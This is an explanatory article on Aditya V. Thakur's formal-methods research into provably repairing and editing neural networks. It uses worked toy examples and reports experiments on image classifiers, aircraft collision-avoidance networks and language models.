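# Aditya V. Thakur on what formal methods can guarantee about neural networks

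## Who Thakur is and what counts as a guarantee

Aditya V. Thakur is a computer scientist at the University of California, Davis, who works on formal methods. Researchers in this field prove mathematically that a program behaves as intended, rather than relying on test runs that may not be representative. Since 2019 he and his students have applied this approach to deep neural networks (DNNs), programs whose behaviour depends on thousands to billions of numbers set by training on examples. Because nobody writes those numbers by hand, nobody can trace a network's mistake to a faulty line of code. Thakur's group looks for ways to change the numbers so that a particular fault is provably gone and little else changes.

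According to Thakur's *Curriculum Vitae* (2023), he studied in Pune and Bangalore and received his doctorate from the University of Wisconsin–Madison in 2014. After a year as a research engineer at Berkeley and two as a software engineer at Google, he joined UC Davis in 2017. He is now an associate professor there and leads the Davis Automated Reasoning Group. His UC Davis profile, *Aditya V. Thakur*, describes the group's purpose as building tools for "provably safe software and trustworthy AI".

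Much of his earlier work concerned ordinary software, including abstract interpretation and decision procedures. Abstract interpretation analyses a program without running it. The analyser tracks a coarse description of the values a variable may take, such as "between 0 and 10", instead of the values themselves. The description may include values that never occur, but it never omits one that can, so any conclusion drawn from it holds for every run. Decision procedures are programs, such as SAT and SMT solvers, that decide whether a logical formula has a solution. Some of this work is in use. The research page of the Davis Automated Reasoning Group lists a formally verified implementation of a standard for secure start-up, which Microsoft runs on its Azure cloud, and an algorithm that NASA and Facebook have built into their program analysers. For people with this training, a guarantee is a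 statement about every case that a written requirement covers, so a high score on a test set does not count as one.

On the same page Thakur calls this work "more urgent" now that people have to rely on software with AI inside it, because neural networks now make decisions in safety-critical systems and AI agents write a growing share of the code that companies deploy. He gives no figures for either trend, so they are best read as the motive for his research. The group has different projects for each. For code, it combines large language models with static analysis (examining a program without running it). For networks, it works on analysis, verification and what it calls provable repair. Thakur takes no position on wider risks from AI on his research page or in his curriculum vitae.

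Thakur wrote the neural-network papers with others, mostly students. His co-author on the early ones was Matthew Sotoudeh, then an undergraduate at Davis. Their workshop paper, *Correcting Deep Neural Networks with Small, Generalizing Patches* (2019), used an SMT solver, a tool from Thakur's older field, to search for small weight changes. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) replaced that search with a kind of optimization that takes much less computation. Thakur then worked with two doctoral students, Zhe Tao and Stephanie Nawas, and an undergraduate, Jacqueline Mitchell, on *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023), which describes a method that leaves the network's architecture unchanged. *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers* (Nawas, Tao and Thakur, 2024) applied the approach to a newer type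 of image-recognition network.

Thakur's papers have used different terms over time for the same core idea, which is to change the parameters of a trained network as little as possible so that it is guaranteed to meet a stated requirement. The 2019 paper uses "patching", as does the title of the grant the US National Science Foundation awarded him in 2021, according to UC Davis College of Engineering's *Breaking Records* (2021). The 2021 paper uses "repair", and later ones use "editing".

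### A network small enough to check by hand

Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate their method with a toy network, N1, which has one input x, three hidden nodes h1, h2 and h3, and one output y. The nodes are arranged in layers, and each node after the input computes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer. Each hidden node then applies an activation function, a fixed non-linear function, to its sum. N1 uses the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

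For inputs between 0 and 2, only h2 and h3 matter. Node h2 receives x, node h3 receives x − 1, and the output is the value of h3 minus the value of h2. When x is 0.5, h2 holds 0.5, h3 receives −0.5 and therefore holds zero, and the output is −0.5. When x is 1.5, h2 holds 1.5, h3 holds 0.5, and the output is −1. A large network works the same way, with more nodes and layers. If v is the list of values in one layer, the next layer holds σ(Wv), where W is a table of weights and σ is the activation function. Without σ, the layers would reduce to a single weighted sum, and the network could represent nothing more complicated than a straight line or a flat plane.

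A graph of N1 for inputs from −1 to 2 consists of three straight pieces. Between −1 and 0 only h1 is active, meaning that it receives a positive number. Between 0 and 1 only h2 is active, and the output is simply −x. Between 1 and 2 both h2 and h3 are active, their slopes cancel, and the output stays at −1. The intervals [−1, 0], [0, 1] and [1, 2] are the linear regions of N1: within each one, the same nodes are on and the network acts as a single linear function. ("Linear" here allows for an added constant. Mathematicians would say "affine".)

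A function with this structure is piecewise-linear, which means that its inputs can be divided into finitely many polytopes and the function is linear on each. A polytope is a bounded convex region with flat sides. With one input it is an interval, with two it is a polygon, and with more it is the higher-dimensional equivalent. A polytope can be described by its sides or by its corners, and Tao, Nawas and colleagues call one described by its corners a V-polytope, after "vertex". Chaining piecewise-linear functions gives another piecewise-linear function, so every network that uses only ReLUs is piecewise-linear, however deep it is. Networks built on smoothly curved activation functions, such as the hyperbolic tangent, are not. The 2021 method can repair a finite list of inputs in either kind of network, but it can repair whole regions only in the piecewise-linear kind.

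A specification states which outputs are allowed for which inputs. Sotoudeh and Thakur write two for N1. The first covers two points, requiring the output at 0.5 to lie between −1 and −0.8 and the output at 1.5 to lie between −0.2 and 0. The second covers a region containing infinitely many inputs, requiring the output to lie between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5.

In both cases the requirement on the output takes the form A·N(x) ≤ b, a list of linear inequalities that must all hold. "Between −1 and −0.8" becomes two of them, y ≤ −0.8 and −y ≤ 1. The form can also express requirements on classification. An image classifier has one output per label and picks the label with the largest output, so "this picture shows a fox squirrel" becomes one inequality for each other label, requiring the fox squirrel output to be larger. The form cannot express "or", so it excludes a rule under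 which either of two answers is acceptable.

That restriction is meant to let a linear program find the repair. A linear program is the problem of making one linear quantity as small as possible while a set of linear inequalities holds. Algorithms solve such problems in polynomial time, meaning that the effort grows manageably with the size of the problem, and industrial software for them is mature. In a repair problem, the unknowns are the changes to a network's weights, the inequalities are the specification, and the quantity to minimize is the total change. A solution is then the smallest repair of its kind. The hard part is expressing the repair of a non-linear network as a linear program.

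### Verifying, repairing and choosing the specification

Formal methods can settle whether a network meets its specification, and often how to make it do so. They cannot help determine whether the specification was the right one, a limit that is easy to forget when a paper has "provable" in its title.

Verifying N1 against its region specification means either proving that the network meets it or finding an input on which it fails. A little algebra is enough here. The output is −x for inputs from 0.5 to 1, so it falls below the permitted minimum of −0.8 once x exceeds 0.8. From 1 to 1.5 the output is −1, which is also too low. So N1 fails, and any input above 0.8 in the range is a counterexample. A tester who tried only 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 would have found nothing wrong. Testing can reveal a fault, but no number of passed tests can prove that a region with infinitely many points has none.

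Real networks need software for this, and the software has become good. In *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (2024), Tao and Thakur point to the verifiers that compete each year in VNN-COMP, an international contest, and cover a wide range of architectures and properties. They conclude that "the success of DNN verification reveals the next challenge", which is to change a network that has failed. Sotoudeh and Thakur had framed their work in the same way three years earlier. Other researchers had built many tools for finding unsafe behaviour, and theirs was for use after such behaviour had been found. Their opening example is a photograph of a fox squirrel that SqueezeNet, an image-recognition network, labels a sea lion with 99% confidence. Once the error is known, the usual remedies are to retrain the network or to continue its training on the problem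 cases, and Sotoudeh and Thakur argue that both are unreliable.

Tao and Thakur's repair problem for regions starts with a network with parameters θ, a polytope P of inputs and a polytope Q of permitted outputs. The task is to find new parameters, as close to θ as possible, such that for every input in P the output lies in Q. This is a harder kind of problem than verification. A verifier treats the weights as constants and lets only the input vary, while a repair solver must also find the weights, and the same weights must work for every input in P. The bounds that verifiers compute therefore do not carry over, because they hold only for the weights used to compute them.

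The word "guaranteed" also separates this work from a large body of research on training networks to respect constraints. Most of that research uses soft constraints, which add a penalty for violations to the quantity that training minimizes. The penalty pushes the network towards compliance but does not ensure it. In *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), Tao and Thakur trained a network to imitate a curve whose slope at x always lies between −x and x. The network imitated both the curve and its slope closely but still broke the slope limits, with a violation rate of 4.30%. After their edit, the rate was zero. The paper also extends specifications from a network's outputs, which the earlier papers constrained, to its gradients, the rates at which the outputs change as the inputs do. However, the proof covers only a finite list of inputs, and Tao and Thakur leave gradient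 guarantees for whole regions to future work.

A proof that a network meets its specification doesn't show that the specification is right. The toy example has two specifications for N1 that no network can satisfy together, because at x = 1.5 one requires an output between −0.2 and 0 and the other requires an output between −0.8 and −0.4. The 2021 method repairs N1 to meet either one, with an equally valid proof in each case. This is harmless in a toy example, where the numbers don't represent anything, but in an aircraft somebody would have to know which specification was right, and they couldn't learn that from the proof.

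This problem is often mild for conventional programs. In a 2023 lecture at IIT Delhi, Kumar Madhukar compared a short program for computing factorials with a network that reads handwritten digits. The entire requirement for the factorial program is that, for a positive input x, the answer must be the factorial of x. But nobody, he argued, can write down what separates a 2 from a 7 across all common styles of handwriting, which is why people use neural networks for the job.

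Instead of trying to write it down, Thakur and his co-authors use a judgement that a person has already made about a particular picture. Their image specifications require the network to match that judgement at the picture itself or in some neighbourhood of it. In one of the 2021 experiments, the specification covers the line from a clear image of a digit to a foggy version of the same image, and the network must give every blend in between the clear image's label. This is a sensible way round Madhukar's difficulty, but people must still judge whether the label is correct and whether such blends resemble the fog in real camera images. If the label is wrong, a network that meets the specification will provably misclassify that picture.

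Sometimes the method limits which specification can be used. Another 2021 experiment uses a network from ACAS Xu, a family of collision-avoidance networks that take five numbers describing an encounter between two aircraft and recommend one of five manoeuvres. Guy Katz and colleagues had shown in 2017 that this network violates a safety property known as φ8. Sotoudeh and Thakur could not use φ8 as it stood. It covers a five-dimensional region, but for networks of that size the available tools could compute linear regions only on two-dimensional slices. It also permits either of two recommendations, and a linear program cannot express that "or". So they picked ten random two-dimensional slices that contained violations. At each point where they imposed a constraint, they required whichever of the two permitted recommendations the faulty network already rated higher.

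The second change is safe, since a network that meets the stricter rule on a slice also meets φ8 there. The first weakens the guarantee, because the proof covers only ten flat slices, which fill none of the volume of a five-dimensional region, and not the points between them. An engineer who needed φ8 itself would have to use a verifier to check the repaired network over the whole region.

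## Guarantees for a finite list of inputs

A repair problem becomes a linear program only if the network's outputs depend linearly on the weights that may change. In an ordinary network they don't, as N1 shows. Suppose the weight on the connection from x to h3 is raised from 1 to 2, so that h3 receives 2x − 1 instead of x − 1. Where h2 and h3 are both active, the output now rises with slope 1 instead of staying flat at −1. But h3 also becomes active at x = 0.5 instead of x = 1, so the last linear region grows from [1, 2] to [0.5, 2].

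The same weights determine both the linear function inside a region and the region's borders, which Sotoudeh and Thakur call coupling. As a result, the output for any single input has a kink when plotted against a weight. At x = 0.75, raising the weight from 1 to 4/3 doesn't change the output, because h3 is still off. Beyond 4/3, h3 is on and the output starts to rise. A network with thousands of nodes can have thousands of such kinks for every input on the list, and a solver has to work out which nodes should be on or off. If weights in several layers may change, the output also contains products of unknowns. Restricting the repair to one layer removes the products but leaves the kinks.

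Sotoudeh and Thakur state that even single-layer repair is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known polynomial-time algorithm. They cite *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification* (Goldberger, Adi and colleagues, 2020), which turns single-layer repair into a verification problem, which is NP-complete. That shows repair is no harder than verification, but proving NP-hardness requires showing that repair is at least as hard. The claim is still true, because any verification problem can be turned into a single-layer repair problem by adding a layer in front of the network, with the constant 1 as its only input. Choosing that layer's weights is then the same as choosing the network's input, so a fast method for single-layer repair would also be a fast method for verification.

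### Repair by verification

Goldberger and colleagues' method swaps the roles of inputs and weights. For a given input, the layers before the edited one produce fixed numbers, so the only unknowns are the weight changes. They build a new network that takes those changes as its input and computes what the modified network would output. A verifier searches for a set of changes, each no larger than some bound δ, that makes the output acceptable. Any set it finds is a repair. If it proves that none exists, no change to that layer within that bound can work. Repeating the search with different values of δ gives the size of the smallest repair to within any chosen tolerance.

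This is a complete answer for the chosen layer, and it does not change the network's architecture. But it can be slow, because the method needs one copy of the new network for every input on the list, and verification time can grow exponentially with network size.

The output layer is an exception because no activation function follows it. There are no kinks, so the repair is a linear program from the start. Goldberger and colleagues used this to study watermarks, which are secret inputs with odd labels that let an owner recognise a copied network. They planted 100 watermarks in a small digit-recognition network and looked for the smallest change to the output layer that would remove one. When they measured size by the largest change to any single weight, removing one watermark lowered the network's accuracy from 97% to 87% on average. When they used the sum of all changes, accuracy averaged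 94% but fell to 56% in the worst case. A provably smallest change can therefore still lower accuracy a lot, and the loss depends on how size is measured.

They also tried to repair an ACAS Xu network by verifying it, adding any counterexample to the list, repairing the network, and verifying again. They stopped the run after several days, while the verifier was checking the third modified network. Sotoudeh and Thakur describe this as repairing only three points in a few days, and contrast it with their own repair of the same network in under thirty seconds. The comparison somewhat overstates their method's advantage, since at least part of those days went to verifying a property over a whole region, which their algorithm does not do. But the exponential worst case is real. In *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Refaeli and Katz later presented a tool for changing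 more than one layer.

### Separating the regions from the outputs

Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid the kinks by changing the architecture. Their decoupled network contains two copies of the original, called the activation channel and the value channel. An input first runs through the activation channel, which determines which nodes are on. It then runs through the value channel, where each node is on or off as it was in the activation channel, regardless of the sign of the number it receives. As long as the two copies have the same weights, the decoupled network computes exactly what the original did.

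A repair changes only one layer of the value channel. The activation channel is unchanged, so the on-off decisions and the borders of the regions stay the same. Layers before the edited one also keep their values. The edited layer's sums are linear in its weights, and every later step in the value channel is linear in what it receives, so the output is a linear function of the edited layer's weights. It is still not a linear function of the input. Editing two layers at once would bring back the products of unknowns.

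For N1, the task is to bring the output at 0.5 from −0.5 into the range from −1 to −0.8, and the output at 1.5 from −1 into the range from −0.2 to 0. Let Δ1, Δ2 and Δ3 be the changes to the weights from x to h1, h2 and h3, and Δ4 the change to the constant −1 in h3. At 0.5 only h2 is on, while at 1.5 both h2 and h3 are on, so the repaired network N′ has the outputs

N′(0.5) = −0.5 − 0.5Δ2

N′(1.5) = −1 − 1.5Δ2 + 1.5Δ3 + Δ4.

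The required range at 0.5 means Δ2 must lie between 0.6 and 1. The smallest choice, 0.6, lowers the output at 1.5 to −1.9, so 1.5Δ3 + Δ4 must add at least 1.7 to reach −0.2. Δ3 can do this with a smaller change than Δ4, because it is multiplied by 1.5. The solution with the smallest sum of changes is therefore Δ2 = 0.6 and Δ3 = 1.133, with Δ1 and Δ4 at zero. The repaired outputs are −0.8 and −0.2, each at the edge of its range. This is typical of smallest repairs, so anyone who wants a safety margin has to write it into the specification.

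The same new weights would not repair the ordinary network N1. At the input 0.5, h3 would receive 2.133 × 0.5 − 1, or about 0.07. Because this is positive, h3 would switch on and push the output up to −0.73, outside the permitted range. The decoupled network prevents this by keeping h3 off until x = 1. There, h3 comes on with a value of 1.133 instead of rising from zero, so the output jumps from −1.6 to about −0.47. This jump does not violate the specification, which covers only the inputs 0.5 and 1.5.

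Sotoudeh and Thakur prove the general result for any finite list of inputs with linear requirements on their outputs. For a given layer, their algorithm either returns a repair that meets every requirement with the smallest possible change to that layer's value weights, or proves that no change to those weights can meet them all. The user can measure the size of a repair by the sum of the changes to individual weights or by the largest one. The algorithm solves a linear program with one row for each inequality and one column for each weight in the layer, and runs in polynomial time.

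In their experiments, they could repair SqueezeNet by changing any one of the ten layers they tried, with up to 400 misclassified photographs. With 752 photographs, seven layers worked, the solver ran out of time on one, and it proved that no repair was possible in the other two. Fine-tuning cannot prove that a repair is impossible, because a failed run may only mean that the engineer chose a poor learning rate.

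However, the proof of impossibility applies only to editing one layer of a decoupled network, whose linear regions cannot move. Tao and colleagues give an example where this restriction matters. Three inputs, 2.5, 3 and 3.5, lie in the same linear region of a toy network. The specification requires an output of at most 0.4 at 2.5, at least 0.5 at 3 and at most 0.5 at 3.5. Because the network is linear in that region, the output at 3 is the average of the outputs at 2.5 and 3.5, so it cannot exceed 0.45 if the other two requirements are met. No decoupled repair exists, whichever layer one edits. An ordinary network can meet the specification by moving a border so that the three inputs no longer share a region.

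The theorem also holds for networks that are not piecewise linear. For a curved activation function such as the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), the value channel uses the tangent line at the input to the activation channel's node. The proof requires only that the line agree with the curve at that point, so any line through the point would work, even if the function has no tangent there. So far this result is only theoretical. According to Tao and colleagues, the 2021 software handles only piecewise-linear functions.

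### Keeping the ordinary architecture

A decoupled network needs software that can run both channels. A simple implementation doubles the network's size, though a better one stores only the original network and the changed layer. In 2023, Tao and colleagues set out to get a guarantee without decoupling. For each input on the list, they decide in advance which nodes will be on or off, normally by copying the pattern in the original network. They then add inequalities, called activation conditions, that force the repaired network to follow this pattern. While the conditions hold, every node stays on a known linear piece, and the output is linear in the edited layer's weights. The repair can also change the constants added in that layer and all later ones, because changing them creates no products of unknowns.

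In N1, h3 must stay off at the input 0.5, so 0.5(1 + Δ3) − 1 + Δ4 must not exceed zero. The decoupled repair breaks this condition. If only the same four numbers may change, the smallest repair that meets it is Δ2 = 0.6, Δ3 = 1.2 and Δ4 = −0.1. Node h3 then receives 2.2x − 1.1, so it switches on only when x exceeds 0.5. The repaired network is an ordinary one with no jump, and its outputs are again −0.8 and −0.2. The absolute values of the changes add up to 1.9, compared with 1.73 for the decoupled repair.

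Activation conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Any solution to the linear program is a true repair, but the program excludes networks that meet the specification with a different activation pattern. If the program has no solution, that proves only that no repair exists for the chosen patterns and editable weights. In the three-input case, the 2023 method also fails if its conditions keep all three inputs on one linear piece. Tao and colleagues found a repair by taking the patterns from the inputs 1.5, 3 and 3.5 instead. An engineer can try other patterns after a failure, but with n nodes there may be as many as 2ⁿ for each input. The method is fast because it does not search them all.

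The 2023 method also supports fewer activation functions than the 2021 theorem, because it must keep each node on a linear piece of its activation function. ReLU has two such pieces. Hardswish, common in image networks, is linear below −3 and above 3 but curved in between. The method's conditions therefore push every affected node out of the curved part, even where the original network's output was already correct. Tanh has no linear piece, so the method cannot edit a layer followed by tanh.

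In return, it works on much larger networks. Tao and colleagues took 50 photographs that ResNet152, an image-recognition network with 60.2 million parameters, had misclassified, and repaired it in 49 minutes by editing one of its last layers. VGG19, with 143.7 million parameters, took 61 minutes. Their reimplementation of the 2021 method ran out of memory on both. A guarantee alone is easy to get for a finite list, because a table that stores the right answers also meets the specification. The group used such a table as a baseline. It took less than a second to build but, unlike the repaired networks, did not improve results on inputs outside the list.

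### Constraints on a network's gradients

Tao and Thakur's 2025 method, ProGrad, extends activation conditions from outputs to gradients. N1's gradient is the slope of its graph, which is −1 at 0.5 and 0 at 1.5. If the first-layer weights can change but h2 and h3 stay on, the slope at 1.5 becomes Δ3 − Δ2, which is linear in the unknowns. In a larger ReLU network, the gradient is the product of all the layers' weight tables, with zeros for the nodes that are off. If only one table contains unknowns and the on-off pattern stays fixed, this product is also linear, so a linear program can constrain it.

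Tao and Thakur prove that any solution to the linear program satisfies the gradient constraints. If the program has no solution, an edit with other patterns might still satisfy those constraints. Their proof also does not establish that the edit is the smallest possible.

ProGrad can freeze most of a network's layers and edit only the rest. For each input on the list, the frozen layers contribute fixed values and gradients, which the software computes once. The size of the linear program therefore depends on the edited layers and grows in proportion to the number of inputs. This allowed Tao and Thakur to edit two language models, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 1.7 billion. They changed only the language modelling head, the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each possible next token. Their constraints concerned Integrated Gradients, a measure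 of how much each word in a sentence contributed to the answer. It is a weighted sum of gradients, so it remains linear in the unknowns. The edits covered 100 or 200 sentences and took between 9 and 32 minutes. They are a smaller step than the parameter counts suggest, because all the layers before the last stayed the same.

In the paper's function-approximation test, the edit also involved only the last layer, and it cut the violation rate from 4.30% to zero. The target was f(x) = −x cos(x) + sin(x) for x from 0 to 3π. Its slope is x sin(x), which touches the limits −x and x wherever the sine reaches −1 or 1, so even a small error there can break them. Tao and Thakur first trained a four-layer network to match both the curve and its slope, and the edit then took 10 seconds. The average squared error of the slope fell from 0.00425 to 0.00011. The linear program was also set up to bring the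 outputs and slopes closer to their true values, so the limits alone do not account for that improvement.

This network uses tanh, which the activation conditions cannot handle. Tao and Thakur explain in the appendix that they could still edit the last layer because no activation function follows it and the tanh layers before it are frozen, so those layers contribute only fixed numbers at each sample. None of the paper's experiments needed activation conditions, because Tao and Thakur edited only the last layer of their image-recognition networks as well. They have proved that ProGrad works on earlier ReLU layers, but their measurements all come from the easiest case, which Goldberger and colleagues had already recognised as linear for outputs.

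Tao and Thakur call the edited network safe, but the linear program imposed the slope limits only at the 2,048 training samples. They acknowledge that ProGrad can so far enforce such limits only at individual inputs. The samples lie about 0.005 apart on average, and the slope of a tanh network changes smoothly, so any violation between them is probably small. To rule out violations, they would need a bound on how fast the slope can change between samples, which the paper does not give.

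## Guarantees for regions with infinitely many inputs

Repairing a network on a finite list of inputs does not guarantee its behavior on the inputs between them. For piecewise-linear networks, a guarantee can cover those inputs too, because a linear function maps a weighted average of inputs to the same weighted average of their outputs. Every point in a polytope is a weighted average of its corners. So if a network is linear on a polytope and its outputs at the corners satisfy a list of linear inequalities, its outputs everywhere else in the polytope satisfy them too.

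### Reducing a region to its corners

N1's graph bends at 1, so N1 is not linear on the interval from 0.5 to 1.5. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore cut the interval at the border between linear regions and impose the specification at both ends of each piece. They call these ends key points. For the pieces [0.5, 1] and [1, 1.5], the key points are 0.5, 1, 1, and 1.5. The input 1 appears twice because the output of a repaired decoupled network can jump there, so the values on both sides of the jump must satisfy the specification.

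The specification requires outputs between −0.8 and −0.4. With the same four weight changes as before, the outputs at the key points are

at 0.5: −0.5 − 0.5Δ2

at 1, from the left: −1 − Δ2

at 1, from the right: −1 − Δ2 + Δ3 + Δ4

at 1.5: −1 − 1.5Δ2 + 1.5Δ3 + Δ4.

(The paper mistakenly prints the left-hand expression for both sides of 1, but this does not affect the answer.) The output at 0.5 must not exceed −0.4, so Δ2 must be at least −0.2. The output just left of 1 must not fall below −0.8, so Δ2 must be at most −0.2. Δ2 must therefore be −0.2, and the other changes can stay at zero. Four checks are thus enough to settle infinitely many inputs. The repaired output falls from −0.4 at 0.5 to −0.8 at 1, then rises to −0.7 at 1.5.

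The borders found in the original network must also be valid in the repaired one, and they are, because decoupling leaves the activation channel unchanged. The proof also requires the repaired network to be linear within each region, which follows from piecewise-linearity. Within a region, every node of the activation channel stays on the same linear piece of its activation function. The matching node of the value channel therefore applies one fixed line throughout the region, and a chain of linear functions is linear. With tanh, the value channel uses a tangent line that changes from each input to the next. The network then need not be linear on any region, however small, so acceptable outputs at a region's corners don't guarantee acceptable outputs inside it. Piecewise-linearity also ensures that there are finitely many regions, which keeps the list of key points finite.

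The reduction is exact for the layer being edited. If the linear program has no solution, no change to that layer can make the decoupled network meet the specification on the whole region.

### The cost of finding every linear region

The linear program takes polynomial time in the number of key points, but that number can be very large because a network can have exponentially many linear regions in the worst case. Sotoudeh and Thakur cite theoretical results that suggest slower growth, roughly mⁿ for a network with m nodes and an n-dimensional polytope. With 300 hidden nodes, as in an ACAS Xu network, mⁿ is 90,000 for a two-dimensional region and more than two trillion for a five-dimensional region.

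To find the regions exactly, Sotoudeh and Thakur used their 2019 method and their tool SyReNN. It was fast for lines through large networks and for planes through medium-sized ones. In the foggy-digit experiment, SyReNN took one second to process 100 lines, which produced 16,024 key points. Repairing the middle layer of the three-layer network then took about eleven minutes, nearly all of it in the linear-program solver.

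The aircraft property φ8 has five dimensions, so Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired it only on their ten random planes, under the stricter rule. The planes produced more than 150,000 key points, and the repair took 21 seconds. The repair worked only on the last layer, and the algorithm proved that no repair existed for any other layer.

The proof does not cover inputs between the repaired planes. Sotoudeh and Thakur collected 5,466 inputs from other planes, and the original network violated φ8 on all of them. The repair corrected most, but 290 (about 5%) stayed wrong, so the repaired network still does not satisfy φ8, the property that motivated the experiment.

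The stricter rule also needs some care, because Sotoudeh and Thakur describe choosing the required recommendation separately at each key point, while the corner argument needs one requirement for all corners of a region. If one corner had to favour the first permitted recommendation and another corner the second, the network could give a third, forbidden recommendation halfway between them. Splitting such regions where the two permitted recommendations tie would remove the problem, but they don't mention doing this in their description of the experiment.

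### Fitting the network to the region

APRNN, a 2023 tool by Tao and colleagues, changes the network until the whole region lies on one linear piece, rather than cutting the region to match the network.

Their example is another toy network with one input and three hidden ReLU nodes. One requirement is that its output lie between 0 and 0.4 for every input from 1.5 to 3. Suppose an engineer repairs the network only at the two ends of that range. The output is then 0.35 at 1.5 and 0.4 at 3, both acceptable, but 0.532 at 2. The second hidden node switches on at 2, so the graph rises to a peak there and then falls.

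In its first step, APRNN adds activation conditions that force each node to be either on at both ends of the interval or off at both. The second node must be off at 1.5 and at 3. Since it receives a linear function of the input, it is then off everywhere in between. The solution moves the bend from 2 to 3, which makes the network linear on the interval, but the output at 3 is 0.5, which is still too high. The second step changes the output layer to correct the outputs at the ends of the interval, which become 0.1 at 1.5 and 0.4 at 3, with a straight line between them. In a deeper network, APRNN repeats the first step for one group of layers after another, so it can edit weights in several layers.

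This does not require the activation function to be piecewise linear. The function may be curved in places, provided it has a linear piece onto which the conditions can push every corner. But pushing the corners there can greatly reduce the network's accuracy on other inputs. When Tao and colleagues repaired 100 foggy digits in a small ReLU network, its accuracy on clear digits fell by 1.3 percentage points. In a network of the same size with the partly curved Hardswish activation, accuracy fell by 25 points. Both experiments used finite lists of inputs, and a region would add more corners to push.

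APRNN improved on the 2021 result for the aircraft network. Tao and colleagues divided the input regions of five safety properties, including φ8, into 27,600 five-dimensional simplices (the equivalent of triangles, with six corners each). The repair took 102 seconds, and the repaired network provably satisfies all five properties for every input they cover. Tao and colleagues give no figure for its performance outside these properties. In a smaller experiment that repaired 24 boxes around known violations, 0.6% of previously safe inputs became unsafe.

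The amount of computation now depends on the number of corners, and an n-dimensional box has 2ⁿ. Local robustness, a common specification for image networks, requires that the label stay the same when every pixel varies by up to some small amount. For a 784-pixel image of a digit, the box has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners. Tao and colleagues let at most 16 pixels vary. With 16, the box has 65,536 corners, and the computation took 3.7 hours.

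Repairing a network on a region with few corners is fast even when the region's points have many coordinates. Tao and colleagues took five foggy images of the digit 8 and rotated each to seven angles. They then repaired the network on five polytopes, each with the seven rotations of one image as its corners, in 59 seconds. The guarantee covers the points inside each polytope, which are overlays of the rotated images. An 8 turned by 5 degrees is generally not an overlay of one turned by 0 and one turned by 10, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. Tao and colleagues tested the angles in between separately and measured a rise in accuracy from 36% to 99%, but the repair doesn't guarantee this.

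### Bounds that depend on the new weights

In 2024 Tao and Thakur introduced PREPARED, a method that uses neither the corners nor the fixed patterns. It sets a lower and an upper bound on each node's value over the whole region, and requires the output bounds to lie within the permitted range. Unlike a verifier's bounds, these are unknowns in the linear program, and inequalities relate them to the new weights. Tao and Thakur call this Parametric Linear Relaxation.

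If a node receives wx, where x lies between 0.5 and 1.5 and the solver chooses w, the largest possible value is 1.5w when w is positive and 0.5w when it is negative. A linear program cannot branch on the sign of w, but it can include a variable u constrained to be at least 0.5w and at least 1.5w. Any such u is a valid upper bound, and the smallest one is exact. The lower bound works the same way.

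If the node then applies a ReLU, the upper bound on its output must be at least u and at least zero, which is again exact. The lower bound is harder because it must lie below the node's lowest input or below zero, and a linear program cannot express "or". Tao and Thakur therefore fix a constant c between 0 and 1 in advance and use c times the lowest input as the lower bound, which is always valid but often too low.

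From the second edited layer on, the incoming bounds are also unknowns, so editing the weights would mean multiplying unknowns together. Tao and Thakur avoid this by freezing the weights of those layers, so that only the added constants can change. They can also freeze any number of early layers completely and use a verifier to calculate fixed bounds on their outputs.

The bounds are looser than the exact reduction because they treat the nodes as if they varied independently. In N1 the output is h3 minus h2. Both nodes rise with x, so the highest h3 never occurs with the lowest h2, but the bounds include that combination. For the requirement of −0.8 to −0.4 on [0.5, 1.5], the smallest edit that such bounds can certify, even with the best constants, lowers the weight into h2 from 1 to 0.4 and the weight into h3 to about 0.67, and subtracts 0.2 from the output. These changes add up to 1.13,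 while the exact repair needed 0.2. PREPARED can therefore make larger changes than necessary, and it can fail where a repair exists.

In return, it takes polynomial time in the size of the network, whatever the dimension of the region. It also handles tanh and sigmoid, because it needs only straight lines that bound each function's curve from above and below. It can handle specifications that contain "or", but this requires solving a mixed-integer program, for which no polynomial-time algorithm is known.

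Tao and Thakur tested PREPARED on 12 of the 15 benchmarks from the 2022 verification competition. In 423 cases a network violated a property, and PREPARED repaired every one within 45 seconds. They also ran APRNN in a loop, in which a separate search supplied counterexamples to repair and a verifier checked the network once the search found no more. The loop repaired 117 of these cases within ten minutes each. When a network had to meet all its properties at once, PREPARED succeeded in 62 of 66 cases and APRNN in 48. The benchmarks come without test data, so the repaired networks' accuracy is unknown. A network that gives every image the same label would satisfy many robustness properties, so a count of successes is weak evidence without accuracy figures.

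Tao and Thakur do report accuracy for their image experiments. For each of two networks, they took 50 foggy images that the network misclassified and required it to give the right label under every small change to any or all of the pixels. The allowed changes to each image form a full box with thousands of dimensions. PREPARED met the requirement for all 50 images in both networks.

| | CIFAR10 network (17.2 million parameters) | TinyImageNet network (51.9 million parameters) |
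|---|---|---|
| Images repaired by PREPARED | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Images repaired by APRNN | 5 of 50 | 12 of 50 |
| Test accuracy before and after PREPARED | 79.2%, 75.3% | 28.9%, 28.2% |
| Share of test images provably robust, before and after PREPARED | 75.8%, 71.5% | 20.5%, 16.8% |
| Time for PREPARED | 88 seconds | 663 seconds |

The repair made the 50 chosen images robust, but about 4% of all test images lost their robustness. The permitted changes were also tiny, at most one brightness level out of 255.

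Tao and Thakur used PREPARED to edit a 12-layer BERT model that classifies the sentiment of sentences. The edit made the model provably robust on all 66 sentences in one set and lowered its accuracy by half a percentage point. But the model was already robust on 60 of the 66, and the guarantee covers only tiny changes to the numbers that encode a sentence, not changes to its wording.

### Rival methods and their objections

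Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, raised two objections to the decoupled network. Its output can jump, as the repaired N1 did, and a change to one layer can alter outputs far from the input that needed fixing. The second objection applies to any method that edits weights. They argue that even the smallest change in weights may not be a small change in what the network does.

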